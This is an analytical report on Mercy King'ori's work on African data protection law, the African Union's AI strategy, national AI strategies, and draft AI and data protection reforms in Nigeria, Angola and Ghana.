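# Mercy King'ori on national AI strategies and AI regulation in Africa

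## King'ori's work on data protection, 2021 to 2023

Mercy King'ori is a lawyer in Nairobi who writes about how African governments regulate personal data and, since 2024, artificial intelligence. She works for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that researches privacy and data policy. According to FPF's staff page *Mercy King'ori*, she is its Policy Manager for Africa and follows new laws, court cases and regulators' decisions in key African jurisdictions. She also leads FPF's Africa team, which, according to FPF's *The FPF Africa Team*, runs a membership council for companies operating in the region. Her readers therefore include businesses that these laws regulate, and much of her writing is a guide to legal texts.

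Nearly all of King'ori's publications before 2024 are about data protection law, the binding rules on how organisations may collect, use, share and transfer information about identifiable people. This work matters for AI because a country with no AI statute may still have a data protection law, and that law may limit automated decisions about people.

### Strategies, policies and laws

A national AI strategy is a government plan that sets goals and priorities for AI. Nobody can sue over it or be fined for ignoring it. A policy is a settled position on how to handle a subject, and it can also be unenforceable. For example, the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, issued its Data Policy Framework in 2022 as guidance that member states are free to ignore. A law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce.

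The Future of Privacy Forum's *Nigeria's New Data Protection Act, Explained* describes how data sovereignty, roughly a state's control over its own data, appears in both a national strategy and a law. It was one of the pillars of Nigeria's National Data Strategy of 2022. Under the Data Protection Act of 2023, the National Assembly must approve any international code for data transfers that touches on data sovereignty. Unlike the strategy, the Act is legally binding on companies.

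Enforcement is usually the job of a data protection authority (DPA), a public body that registers organisations, hears complaints, carries out inspections and issues guidance. Many DPAs can also impose fines, and some must approve certain uses or exports of data in advance.

The part of data protection law most directly relevant to AI is the right concerning automated decision-making (ADM), where a computer system decides something about a person with little or no human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on which many African laws draw, contains such a right. Section 37 of the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) gives people a right not to have a computer alone make a decision about them from their personal data, including by profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

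Both conditions must hold. Templars' *Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025), a law firm's note, applies the section to hiring. If software rejects an applicant and nobody at the company looks at the file, the decision is solely automated and has a serious effect, so the right applies. If a recruiter reads the software's ranking and then makes their own decision, the decision is not solely automated and section 37 does not apply.

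There are three exceptions. An organisation may use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a written law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person consents. Even so, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, put their own point of view and contest the result. In practice this makes the right look less like a ban than like a right of appeal, since a lender or employer will often be able to point to a contract or a consent form. (The Act does put some limits on consent. Silence does not count, and it is relevant whether a company made its service conditional on consent to processing it did not need.)

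Under other sections, an organisation must tell people about any automated decision-making, its significance and its likely consequences before collecting their data. It must also assess the risks before any processing that is likely to be high-risk, and consult the regulator if the risk stays high despite the planned safeguards. None of these provisions mentions AI, but they apply to a machine-learning system just as they would to a simple scoring formula. Templars wrote in August 2025 that Nigeria had no statute primarily governing AI tools, but it still advised employers that the law restricts those tools. The Act does not cover AI systems that use no personal data.

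### Seven regulators and their budgets

King'ori's first piece for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) in this period analysed the High Court of Kenya's judgment of 14 October 2021, which declared the government's planned digital identity card, the Huduma Card, unconstitutional. Her next piece, written with her colleague Hunter Dorwart, was a much broader report, *A Look into DPA Strategies in the African Continent*, dated 12 May 2022. Thirty-three African countries had comprehensive data protection laws by then, but most writing on these laws stopped at their enactment. King'ori and Dorwart (2022) examined what regulators were doing with the laws by reading the official documents of seven regulators.

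| Country | Main document | Some of its figures |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Strategic plan, 2022–2025 | 10 staff in 2021, 92 approved posts; forecast resource gap of 76% |
| Nigeria | Performance report, 2019–2020 | 635 audit filings, 7 enforcement actions |
| South Africa | Strategic plan, 2020–2025 | About 271 complaints in 2020, target of 700 for 2025 |
| Benin | Annual report, 2019 | 91 decisions on authorisations and declarations, 4 complaints |
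| Mauritius | Annual report, 2020 | 12,809 applications to register as a data controller, 60 complaints |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Annual report, 2019 | 46 data protection complaints; 39 formal opinions and decisions, none about personal data |
| Burkina Faso | Annual report, 2020 | 855 complaints, 123 inspections, budget down 20% |

King'ori and Dorwart's main finding was that lack of funding held the regulators back. Most of the documents name it as a major barrier, and several DPAs were looking for income from registration fees or penalties. King'ori and Dorwart worried that relying on these sources could stop the DPAs from doing their jobs properly. Independence from the rest of government was also a common concern, partly because the EU considers it when deciding whether personal data can flow freely to a country.

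Enforcement was scarce, and most DPAs were busy with authorisations and registrations. Cape Verde's authority had issued 1,307 authorisations since 2015 and published no fines. Tunisia's authority was an exception, with 117 fines in 2020. King'ori and Dorwart thought limited budgets might explain the general caution, since formal investigations are expensive.

Despite the word "strategies" in the title, only Kenya and South Africa had multi-year strategic plans. The other five chapters rely on annual or performance reports, and those for Benin and Côte d'Ivoire covered 2019, more than two years before publication. These documents are also the regulators' own accounts, and their figures are hard to compare across countries. Still, a regulator has little reason to understate its staff numbers, except perhaps when seeking government funding. Low staffing directly affects the ADM right, because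 an office of ten people will not often check whether a lender's human reviewer reads the files. King'ori has kept asking whether anyone can enforce the rules, and the same question applies to AI.

### An "African conception" of privacy

King'ori next wrote an essay of her own, *Looking Back to Forge Ahead*, in which she asked whether there is, or could be, an African idea of privacy distinct from the European and American ones. She drew on historical scholarship, constitutions and the text of regional data protection instruments. The essay is undated, but FPF's list of posts places it after the DPA report and before her work on the AU's framework.

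Earlier scholars tended to conclude that privacy hardly existed in communal African societies. King'ori thinks they did so because they assumed that privacy must grow out of individualism, and because they relied on written records in places where people passed on knowledge orally. She cites as counterevidence a proverb of the Agikuyu of East Africa, meaning that the affairs of the home must not go out into the open. Colonial rule then hindered the development of local ideas about privacy. From 1920 the British in Kenya made African men working on settler farms wear around their necks the *kipande*, an identity document with their fingerprints and employment history. The men resented it as humiliation and control but did not object to it as a violation of privacy, which King'ori regards as a missed opportunity.

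Formal privacy rights came from outside, through the independence constitutions. Post-independence leaders scrapped many of these, and the rights returned partly because lenders made bills of rights a condition of economic support in the 1970s and 1980s. Data protection laws based on European models followed. In her view, importing these rights and laws "dealt a serious blow" to attempts to develop an African conception of privacy.

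But she does not conclude that the imported laws are wrong for Africa. She writes that they can be defended because more Africans now want protection for their dignity and freedom, especially against their own governments. She adds that it may be too early to tell whether poor implementation comes from foreign values or a lack of political will. Some regional texts do provide for communal rights, including the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity, electronic commerce and personal data protection, though few national laws have followed its provision. She leaves open whether an African conception will emerge and whether the continent needs one.

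The historical case for precolonial privacy in Africa is suggestive but fairly thin. King'ori herself calls the evidence anecdotal and warns that Africa is not a monolith, so one proverb cannot represent the whole continent. The question of how privacy should fit local realities has held up better than any answer to it. She was still arguing that privacy must suit those realities in work that the University of Copenhagen's *New blog post by Mercy King'ori on the nuances of privacy* (2025) describes.

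### The African Union's Data Policy Framework

The AU tried to set out an African approach of its own in the Data Policy Framework, which it released on 28 July 2022. King'ori, Quee and Dorwart describe the framework's contents in *The African Union's Data Policy Framework*. Their analysis was out by 30 March 2023, the date of an IAPP notice, *AU Data Policy Framework contains 'nuanced views' of data sovereignty, localization*, that credits it to King'ori alone. FPF lists all three authors.

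The Framework is a plan for a single African digital market, and the AU calls data protection its "backbone". The AU wants each member state to have an independent, properly funded DPA and to require risk assessments for new technologies. It also wants states to ratify the Malabo Convention and set minimum standards for moving data across borders. King'ori and her co-authors highlight the Framework's treatment of data sovereignty, which the AU supports in general, though it discourages broad requirements to keep data inside a country (data localisation). They also highlight collective privacy rights and the AU's warning against relying too heavily on individual consent. The hope is that African states will become "standard makers" rather than the "standard takers" they had been.

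They say that their post describes the Framework and does not look for its problems. *African Union's data policy framework and data protection in Africa* is more critical. It concludes that the Framework offers little to improve data protection at any level, and that states will probably ignore it as they ignored the Malabo Convention. The DPA report gives some support to this pessimism. Telling a government to fund its regulator properly is good advice, but Kenya's regulator had already told its government about the 76% gap.

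### Nigeria's 2023 Act

Nigeria's president signed the Data Protection Act on 12 June 2023, and FPF later published an explainer on it. King'ori's authorship of the explainer is unconfirmed, so its judgements are best credited to FPF. It certainly follows the method she uses elsewhere, including in an overview of Tanzania's 2022 law that she wrote with Katerina Demetzou, of going through a statute section by section and comparing it with its predecessors and similar foreign laws. The explainer compares the Act with Nigeria's 2019 data protection regulation, the 2022 Bill, the GDPR and, in places, Kenya's Act.

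The comparison found a substantive change in the rules on automated decision-making. The 2022 Bill exempted organisations from offering human intervention, a hearing or a way to contest an automated decision if they relied on another law to justify it. The Act removed this exemption. The change matters most for government systems, which are the most likely to rely on such a law.

FPF criticised the Act for lacking a detailed procedure for people to exercise their rights and for leaving it unclear what triggers a penalty. The maximum penalty for organisations "of major importance" is 10 million naira (about $22,000 at the time) or 2% of annual gross revenue, whichever is higher. This new category depends on how many people's data an organisation handles or how much the data matters to the country. The Act did settle a long dispute over who the regulator was, by establishing a new Nigeria Data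 Protection Commission in law.

In the explainer, FPF expected the 2019 regulation to stay in force alongside the Act, but BudgIT's *Analysis of Nigeria's Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the newer framework has replaced it. FPF wrote that the Act commenced on signature, while BudgIT says it took full effect in September 2025. The later date probably reflects the Commission's implementing directive. Nigerian legislators have proposed amendments to the Act since it passed.

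### Regional blocs and the Malabo Convention

King'ori's sole-authored report on Africa's regional economic communities (RECs), the sub-regional blocs of states, appeared in February 2024 but belongs with this work. In *RECs*, King'ori (2024) asked how far the blocs had harmonised countries' rules, meaning brought them closer together so that they work across borders. She compared the data protection texts of four blocs with one another and with the Malabo Convention.

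Only the west African bloc, ECOWAS, had a binding text, its Supplementary Act of 2010. The southern and central African blocs had voluntary model laws, and the East African Community had a set of recommendations. The texts share most of their principles, largely because three of them draw on the EU's 1995 data protection directive, but they differ on practical matters such as data transfers. The southern African model law restricts transfers even to another country in the bloc if that country has not adopted the model law. The western and central African texts restrict only transfers that leave the bloc, and the East African one has no transfer rules.

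The Malabo Convention, in force since June 2023, did not resolve this. It contains the usual principles and rights, and bars data transfers out of the AU without adequate protection, but has no mechanism for transfers between members. It defines neither biometric data nor profiling, which makes it harder to apply to AI. Each state designs its own DPA, and no continental body enforces the treaty.

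King'ori concludes that having too many models has contributed to fragmentation, because governments pick from several texts and nobody can hold them to one. The texts clearly differ, but their effect is harder to judge, and she admits that the influence of the East African recommendations on national law is unclear. She finds that national governments now drive developments, though she still sees a role for the blocs in coordinating them. She used the same method of comparing legal approaches in *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa* (2025).

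AI is a minor topic in all of this work. The AU's framework lists it among fields that deserve research funding and calls for common technical standards. The DPA report briefly mentions a guide on health data and AI that Mauritius's regulator published during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the ECOWAS text of 2010 has an article on automated decisions. None of these publications examines or compares national AI strategies. King'ori first wrote directly about an AI strategy in 2024. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, by Akana and King'ori, gives data protection law a key role in regulating AI.

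## Comparing national AI strategies with the African Union's strategy, 2024

King'ori and Chuma Akana, a former summer fellow at FPF, published their post in November 2024. It is mainly a guide to the Continental AI Strategy, which the AU's Executive Council approved in Accra that July. One short section compares the strategy with national documents. This is probably the closest her work for FPF comes to a survey of national AI strategies, so it is worth checking against those documents.

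### The Continental AI Strategy

The strategy binds nobody. The AU asks its members to "domesticate" it, which means writing and carrying out national AI strategies of their own. The summary of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sets out five focus areas:

- using AI for development, for example in farming, health and education
- addressing its risks
- building capabilities, such as electricity, computing power, datasets and skills
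- cooperating within Africa and with other regions
- attracting public and private investment

Akana and King'ori use this list. The main body of the strategy has a sixth area, an inclusive governance and regulatory framework, which the summary includes in the area on risks. This small difference matters to their argument because they present governance as the foundation for everything else the AU wants to do.

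The AU puts governance first among its fifteen action areas. But by my count only three (governance, ethical principles and technical standards) are mainly about rules for AI, or five if you include information integrity and Africa's role in global AI governance. Most of the others are about getting people to use AI, teaching them to build it and funding it. Someone who knew the strategy only from the post might think it focuses more on regulation than it does.

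The AU strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members are to set up governance structures, write national strategies and raise funds. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start in 2028. A government could therefore keep to the schedule for the first two years by producing documents. The first phase had not begun when the post appeared.

### Five governance activities

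The AU describes its approach to governance as "multi-tiered", by which it means five kinds of activity.

The first is to apply existing laws and amend them where necessary. The AU lists nine kinds of law that matter for AI, including intellectual property, competition and whistleblowing laws. Akana and King'ori pick out four of them (data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection and inclusion) and put data protection in their title. The AU's list does not rank data protection above the other eight, although the AU often returns to it elsewhere.

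They have a good reason for the emphasis, since data protection laws already restrict some automated decisions. They attribute such restrictions only to "some" African laws, which understates how common they are. In *State of AI Regulation in Africa*, Tsebee and Oloyede (2024) found a right not to be subject to automated decision-making in 33 of the continent's 37 data protection laws. Enforcement against AI was much rarer. The post mentions action by the authorities in Senegal and Morocco over facial recognition, and Tsebee and Oloyede give the details. Morocco's authority announced a seven-month moratorium on the technology in 2019 and later extended it to the end of 2020. In 2023, Senegal's authority refused to let a company use facial recognition to monitor its employees.

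The AU says governments should then look for gaps in the law on, for example, protections for gig workers, standards for buying AI systems with public money, and approval of AI used as a medical device. Akana and King'ori add bias and discrimination, which the AU raises in a different chapter. Existing laws may not cover a system that treats people worse because of their race or gender, or that infers private facts about them from other data.

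The third activity is writing national strategies that fit a country's development priorities, after open consultation with business, academia and civil society. Consultation already varied between countries. *The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, drew on eight workshops, eight surveys and a round of interviews, with more than 120 participants. A government group wrote Mauritius's 2018 strategy and, according to Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, consulted for one month.

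Fourth, the AU wants tools for assessing AI systems and institutions to oversee them. It recommends impact assessments such as the one designed by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which can include asking communities how a system has affected them. It also wants each state to have an independent body that enforces standards and gives people a way to seek redress. At the continental level, it proposes an advisory board and an AI Ethics Board. The Ethics Board would review applications from research groups planning large new systems, though it is unclear what would make a group apply. The post leaves out one of the AU's more practical ideas, a public register of the AI systems in use in each country, which would list the people affected, any incidents and how to complain.

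The last activity is ongoing, African-led research on new risks and on whether the governance tools work. It includes testing new policies in a controlled setting before applying them widely.

The AU also plans to write model AI laws that its members can adapt. King'ori had concluded earlier in 2024 that Africa's data protection rules were fragmented partly because there were too many model texts. She and Akana do not raise that concern about AI, though it seems to apply.

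### Which countries had a strategy

Even counting the strategies was difficult in 2024. Three lists from that year disagree.

| Country | Tsebee and Oloyede, March | African Union, July | Akana and King'ori, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, Benin, Mauritius, Senegal | Strategy | Strategy | Strategy |
| Egypt | Charter on responsible AI | Strategy | Strategy |
| Ghana | Strategy | In preparation | In preparation |
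| Kenya | No strategy | In preparation | In preparation |
| Nigeria | In preparation | In preparation | Strategy |
| Rwanda | Policy | Strategy | Policy |

Some of this is only labelling, since Rwanda called its document a policy and the AU counted it as a strategy. Egypt's absence from the first list looks like an oversight, because Tsebee and Oloyede themselves mention the Egyptian council that helps implement "the AI strategy".

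Nigeria is the more important case because its *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is labelled a draft. The minister responsible released it on 3 August 2024 and asked the public for comments, according to Babalola's *The Draft National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*, a critical response by a Nigerian commentator on data protection. The final version did not appear until September 2025, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. Akana and King'ori were therefore right that Nigeria had released a strategy, but they should have said that it was a draft.

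The post lists Egypt but doesn't describe its strategy. The annex to the African Union's document dates the strategy to 2021 and describes plans for AI in government, training, support for start-ups and work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Kenya, King'ori's own country, had no finished strategy, and the post lists it among the countries taking steps towards one.

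### What the national documents had in common

Akana and King'ori find five themes that the AU shares with national governments: following global best practice, acquiring high-quality and diverse data, promoting AI in similar industries, adopting it in both the public and private sectors, and applying ethical principles that respect human rights.

Rwanda fits as their example of global best practice because its Ministry of ICT and Innovation promised to train regulators in line with "emerging global standards and best practices" and to seek membership of international AI governance bodies.

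They cite Rwanda, Benin and Nigeria as examples on data. Rwanda planned a task force to write rules for data sharing, and one of its measures of success was the size in bytes of the open datasets available to researchers. The *National Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy* (2023), from Benin's Ministry of Digital Affairs and Digitalization, called for government departments to appoint chief data officers and feed their data into a common processing system. Both governments mostly wanted more and better data, and paid less attention to the diversity of data that the AU wants so that AI systems suit African users.

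Mauritius is the post's example of a country that promotes AI in the same industries as the AU, but the industries only partly match. The projects described by the Commonwealth, an association of mostly former British territories that includes Mauritius, cover healthcare and farming, both AU priorities. They also cover manufacturing, energy, transport and the ocean economy, so Mauritius could equally serve as an example of difference.

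The evidence for the theme of ethics is stronger, at least on paper. Rwanda had published ethical guidelines, and Mauritius had proposed a permanent ethics committee. Digital Watch's *Nigirian National AI Strategy (NAIS) 2024* lists responsible and ethical conduct among the draft's guiding principles. Mauritius also proposed a working group to amend its data protection legislation. Akana and King'ori do not mention this proposal, although it would have been good evidence for their view that data protection law has a large role.

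A sixth theme could be how closely these governments tied AI to their existing development plans. Benin's strategy builds on its National Development Plan and Rwanda's on its Vision 2050. In *Decoding Mauritius' National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Hadebe and Chetty find that the Mauritian recommendations align well with the country's Vision 2030.

### Rwanda's sectors and Benin's laws

The post describes two differences from the AU's approach, and both look smaller on inspection.

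According to Akana and King'ori, the African Union's list of sectors is agriculture, healthcare, public services, climate change, and peace and security, while Rwanda's includes all of these plus others such as construction, banking, digital payments and e-commerce. But their list for the African Union omits education, which the African Union names as one of its top three sectors, along with agriculture and health.

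The comparison is also inaccurate about Rwanda. The policy summary that Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation published lists five flagship sectors: healthcare, banking and digital payments, e-commerce and trade, transportation, and agriculture. It does not list construction, climate change, or peace and security among them, and it treats public services as a separate priority area. The post may draw on the longer policy, which could explain why it mentions construction. Rwanda gave commerce more prominence than the AU did, but the contrast is not sharp, because the AU tells governments to consider financial services when they write their strategies.

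The other difference is about law. The post contrasts the AU's multi-tiered approach with that of countries such as Benin, which see AI governance mostly as updating existing frameworks. Benin's Ministry of Digital Affairs and Digitalization did use the word "update" for its fourth objective, under which it planned to add provisions on AI ethics and liability to the country's digital and criminal codes. The digital code's section on personal data already required impact assessments, and the ministry wanted the AI provisions to do the same.

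However, amending existing laws is the first of the AU's five activities, so on this point Benin was doing what the AU recommends. Benin also planned to go beyond an update, since one of its specific objectives was to "adopt legislation regulating AI", and it expected to have a regulatory body for AI eventually. Benin is better described as a country that meant to put its AI rules in the existing code that already contained its data protection rules.

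### Benefits and safeguards

Akana and King'ori see a tension in African policymaking between gaining the benefits of AI and requiring strong safeguards against its risks. Their clearest example is data. AI systems need a lot of local data to work well for Africans, but much of it is held by agencies and companies that lack the means to share it. The AU therefore wants open data, shared regional data pools and easier cross-border transfers. It also wants stronger protection for personal information, and warns that privacy breaches harm children, women and girls most.

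They answer that secure access to data matters as much as protecting it, and that the AU's 2022 Data Policy Framework offers guidance on balancing the two. This settles little, because the AU puts some of its emphasis on sharing non-personal data, while a system for diagnosing patients or scoring borrowers will usually need records about people.

Benin's plan has a more concrete version of the same problem, which the post does not discuss. The Ministry of Digital Affairs and Digitalization scheduled AI projects for all five years of the plan, but legislation on ethics and liability for the third and fourth. The candidate projects include predicting crimes and analysing footage from city cameras. The ministry planned a controlled environment for AI projects until the law was ready, but scheduled that for the third year too.

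The other main concern in the post is fragmentation. Only 15 of the AU's 55 members had ratified the Malabo Convention, and Akana and King'ori expect differences in privacy procedures, security safeguards and transparency rules to persist. They close with their own recommendation that African countries integrate and harmonise data protection principles and other ethical considerations as they develop frameworks for AI. The recommendation is quite general, and they do not say which principles should come first or whether a country needs a standalone AI law.

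Nearly all the more specific ideas in the post, including the oversight bodies, the ethics board and the regional instrument on data transfers, are the AU's proposals. The post is plainly favourable to the AU's strategy, but describing a proposal is weak evidence that King'ori would have made it herself.

### The Tsebee and Oloyede report

The same caution applies to *State of AI Regulation in Africa*, which Tech Hive Advisory and the Center for Law & Innovation published in March 2024. Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede wrote it. King'ori is one of six contributors, and nothing in it shows who contributed what, so its conclusions are not hers alone.

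Tsebee and Oloyede sort their material by the kind of action taken, in eight categories:

- national strategies
- policies, roadmaps and charters
- task forces and expert bodies, which 15 countries had
- ethical principles
- the work of data protection authorities
- participation in global discussions of AI
- attempts at AI legislation
- rules for particular sectors

This is a broader scope than Akana and King'ori used, and it covers more of what is relevant to regulation. No African country had a standalone AI law in March 2024, but some had binding rules on particular uses. In 2021, for example, Mauritius's financial regulator issued rules requiring firms that offer AI-based financial advice to have a licence and procedures for managing risk. A comparison limited to national strategies omits these rules, even though a company in Mauritius would have had more reason to read them than the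 country's 2018 strategy.

Both texts support using existing law. Tsebee and Oloyede recommend enforcing and refining current laws before passing new ones, and expect data protection authorities to become "proxy regulators" of AI. They are more worried than Akana and King'ori about whether those authorities can cope. They again cite Mauritius, where the data protection office went from 2016 to 2022 without approval for several crucial posts and could not replace staff who left.

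### From text to practice

Comparing policy texts is a reasonable way to find out what governments say they want, which legal route they prefer, and whether their plans have deadlines, a budget and somebody in charge. Benin's plan, for instance, had 123 actions and an estimated cost of 4.68 billion CFA francs (about €7 million). Akana and King'ori mostly compare themes and make little use of such details.

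Shared themes are harder to interpret. Akana and King'ori write that many countries "appear to have considered" principles in the AU's strategy even where their own documents came first, and they take this as a sign of convergence. But Mauritius, whose strategy dates from 2018, could not have considered a text that the AU adopted in 2024. Shared advisers are a more likely explanation. UNESCO gave the AU technical support, and Germany's development agency and The Future Society, a non-profit, helped with Rwanda's policy. The Future Society also ran consultation workshops for the strategies of Ghana and Tunisia. Some of the themes, such as good data, are also so broad that almost any government would share them.

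The text of a strategy does not show whether it was carried out, and Mauritius is the clearest case. Its strategy matches the AU's on several themes, and the post treats it as an example of agreement. Yet the OECD found that it lacked a robust implementation plan, dedicated funding and clear accountability. The strategy also proposed a national AI council, which never received statutory authority, according to the Mauritian newspaper L'Express.

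Studying how a strategy is implemented requires looking at budgets, appointments, contracts and enforcement decisions. King'ori had worked with some of this material in her 2022 report with Dorwart. In November 2024 it was too early for such a study of the AU's strategy, but not for one of Mauritius's, which was already six years old.

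## AI rules inside data protection law, 2025 and 2026

The AU's plan for shared regional data pools depends on organisations being able to send personal data legally between African countries. King'ori's June 2025 issue brief, *Cross-Border Data Flows in Africa*, covers how far the law allows this. The brief is mostly about digital trade, but the same rules would apply to combining, for example, hospital records from Kenya and Rwanda to train a diagnostic system.

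### Moving data between African countries

King'ori sorts African countries into two groups. Some have no rules on transferring personal data abroad, either because their data protection law omits them or because they have no such law. The rest restrict transfers, including those to other African countries. This classification is so broad that it puts Kenya, whose law gives companies numerous grounds for sending data abroad, in the same group as Rwanda, whose law requires them to store personal data in the country unless the regulator has certified otherwise. King'ori distinguishes the regimes better in her annex on five countries. In Côte d'Ivoire, for example, a company needs the regulator's approval in advance, and a month without a reply counts as a refusal.

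Many of the laws offer similar ways to transfer data abroad. A regulator can find that another country protects data adequately, or approve standard contract terms for the recipient to sign. King'ori finds that these tools rarely work well in practice. When she wrote, Rwanda was the only African country with model contract terms, and no country had a working certification scheme. A Nigerian court had annulled a list of approved destinations because the assessment behind it did not meet the legal requirements.

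King'ori proposes that the AU compare national laws with its own texts, so that countries with equivalent protection can recognise each other's rules. She also wants standard contract terms for the whole AU, pilot schemes for data sharing within the regional blocs, and periodic checks on what data localisation costs the economy. The contract terms seem the most practical, since many national laws already allow for them. Her hopes for the blocs seem less well founded, because their earlier frameworks had little influence on national laws.

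King'ori makes only two recommendations about AI in the brief: rules requiring the datasets used in automated decisions to represent the population, and more investment in African-led AI research. She does not explain why cross-border data transfers matter for building AI, but a later FPF study supplies most of the argument. Developers lack local data to train models on, and good data protection could make it possible to collect and use such data responsibly. Pooling data across borders would help small countries in particular. This argument is plausible, though neither text names an AI project that transfer rules have delayed.

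### Seven countries' reforms

That study is *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). The technology news site TechCabal dates it to March 2026. FPF's staff page lists it among King'ori's posts, and she discusses it in an FPF video, *Data Protection Reforms in Africa*, which presents it as FPF's own analysis. She is presumably an author, but it is safer to credit the study's judgements to FPF.

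FPF names three main drivers of reform: making foreign companies accountable through some local presence, dealing with AI systems that process personal data, and aligning with international frameworks.

| Country | Reform | Main aim | Stage, according to FPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | Chapter on AI, with special rules on credit scoring | Regulating AI | Draft |
| Ghana | Property rights in personal data; rules on emerging technologies | Modernising the 2012 Act | Bill |
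| Nigeria | Local offices for social media companies; registration of app developers | Accountability of online companies | Two bills |
| Kenya | Proof of local registration for foreign companies; possible appeals tribunal | Fixing problems with enforcement | Under negotiation |
| Mauritius | Closer alignment with EU and AU standards | Attracting outsourcing business | Planned |
| Botswana | Direct duties for data processors; risk assessments | Filling gaps in the 2018 Act | Enacted 2024 |
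| Seychelles | Audits, fines and new ways to transfer data | Replacing a 2002 Act that was never implemented | Enacted 2023 |

The study shows that governments are rewriting their data protection laws for many reasons, of which AI is one. Only Angola and Ghana would write AI into theirs. Some of the other reforms would affect AI incidentally. One of the Nigerian bills would make app developers assess their data protection risks every year, and Kenya's reforms grew partly out of a parliamentary inquiry into Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises. Mauritius has been adjusting its law for EU outsourcing clients since well before the current interest in AI, and Botswana does not fit any of the three drivers very well.

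TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*, an article built around an interview with King'ori, attributes the word "backdoor" to FPF's analysts and says the study suggests that this method is becoming the defining feature of a second wave of African digital reform. The study does not use that word or make so strong a claim. TechCabal also lists South Africa instead of Ghana among the seven countries, although FPF uses South Africa as its example of a country considering a separate AI law. "Backdoor" is a strange description of Angola's reform, because the regulator published the AI chapter and asked the public to comment on it.

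### A refused loan in Angola

The Angolan draft would revise a 2011 law. FPF thinks the draft stands out because Angola's regulator added specific rules for AI and for credit, while most African laws copy their automated decision-making (ADM) clause from Article 22 of the GDPR.

Suppose a woman in Luanda applies for a loan on her phone. The lender's software checks a credit report, gives her a low score and refuses her within seconds, without anyone at the company looking at the application.

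Under Article 23, which covers credit, the lender would have needed her consent to use her credit and solvency data. Because the refusal was based on a credit report, the lender would have to tell her so, give her access to the report and identify its source. She might then find that it listed a debt she had already repaid. The lender would also have to explain the algorithm and the criteria it used, and she would have a right not to face a fully automated evaluation that could profile her negatively.

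Article 33, the general ADM clause, would probably help her less. As FPF summarises it, the article covers decisions with legal effects, and a lender could argue that refusing a loan does not change her legal position. The right also does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract or if she explicitly consented. In that case, the lender would have to explain its criteria and procedures clearly to her, excluding any trade secrets.

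Article 37 applies specifically to AI systems. An applicant refused a loan could ask for information about the system, demand an explanation of the refusal, challenge it and insist that a person take part in the decision. The right to an explanation covers recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so she could use it even if a loan officer had read the system's score and made the final decision.

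A general clause such as section 37 of Nigeria's Act would give her only the rights to human intervention and to contest the result, and she would have neither if a loan officer had made the decision. The clause does not itself require the lender to show her the credit report or explain the algorithm, though she might obtain some of this through a separate right of access to her data. According to the law firm CMS, Angola's 2011 law already contains a right concerning automated individual decisions, so the draft would mainly add the detailed rights to explanations and credit information.

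None of these rules would entitle her to the loan, and a human reviewer could refuse her again. It would also be hard for her to discover discrimination from her own file, because an explanation of one refusal would not reveal a pattern across applicants. TechCabal cites a July 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. It found that one Nigerian lender's training data led to a 23% lower approval rate for women, although women had the better repayment record. Article 38 of the Angolan draft would require companies to manage their data to prevent discrimination, but someone with access to the lender's records would have to check that it had done so.

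FPF presents the credit rules as a response to problems specific to Angola, but its study does not show that they came from local experience. Its evidence of harm from digital lending comes from Kenya, and FPF also notes that the EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. The rules may still suit Angola well.

### Angola's separate AI bill

Angola has decided to revise its data protection law, but it has also drafted an AI law. FPF's contrast between Angola and South Africa, which plans a separate AI law, is therefore too simple. Oloyede and Adaramola's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill that would create a new AI authority and place stricter duties on "Critical AI", which includes systems used in energy and transport infrastructure. The bill would also require developers and providers to compensate people harmed by their systems, regardless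 of who was at fault.

Oloyede and Adaramola see the two drafts as complementary, with the AI bill governing the product and the data protection draft governing the personal data that goes into it. The loan applicant would benefit from both. Under the AI bill she could reject a decision made only by AI, or ask the provider to make it again with a person involved.

The drafts may conflict over training data. The AI bill would, under certain conditions, let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. Article 82 of the data protection draft would make it a crime to scrape personal data without consent or legal authorisation, whatever the purpose. A developer who copied a news site might comply with the AI bill and still commit an offence under Article 82, because news articles contain personal data such as names.

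### Ghana's property rights

Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations took a broader approach in its *Data Protection Bill, 2025*, which has one clause on regulating emerging technologies and another on automated decisions. According to FPF, the 2012 Act only requires organisations to notify people of automated decisions. Under the bill, people could get an explanation and contest the outcome, and a human would have to oversee the system.

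The more unusual proposal would make personal data the property of the person it describes. Companies and public bodies would be custodians with a duty of care, and would not gain ownership by processing the data. FPF expects significant consequences for AI development and other secondary uses of data. For example, a hospital that wanted to train a model on old patient records might have to ask the patients for permission. People can usually sell their property, but FPF does not discuss whether a person could permanently give up ownership of their data.

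The bill would also keep data in Ghana by default, unless this impaired business operations. Transfers would need the person's consent, the regulator's approval and further safeguards. This default seems wider than the targeted, limited restrictions King'ori had advised governments to use. She told TechCabal that data sovereignty is about "identifying certain forms of data that should remain within borders for legal reasons".

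Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations has also drafted a separate bill, the *Emerging Technologies Bill, 2025* (2025), with clauses on discrimination and bias, human oversight and a right to redress. The two countries in the study that would put AI rules in their data protection laws have therefore each drafted a second law.

### Neither draft is law yet

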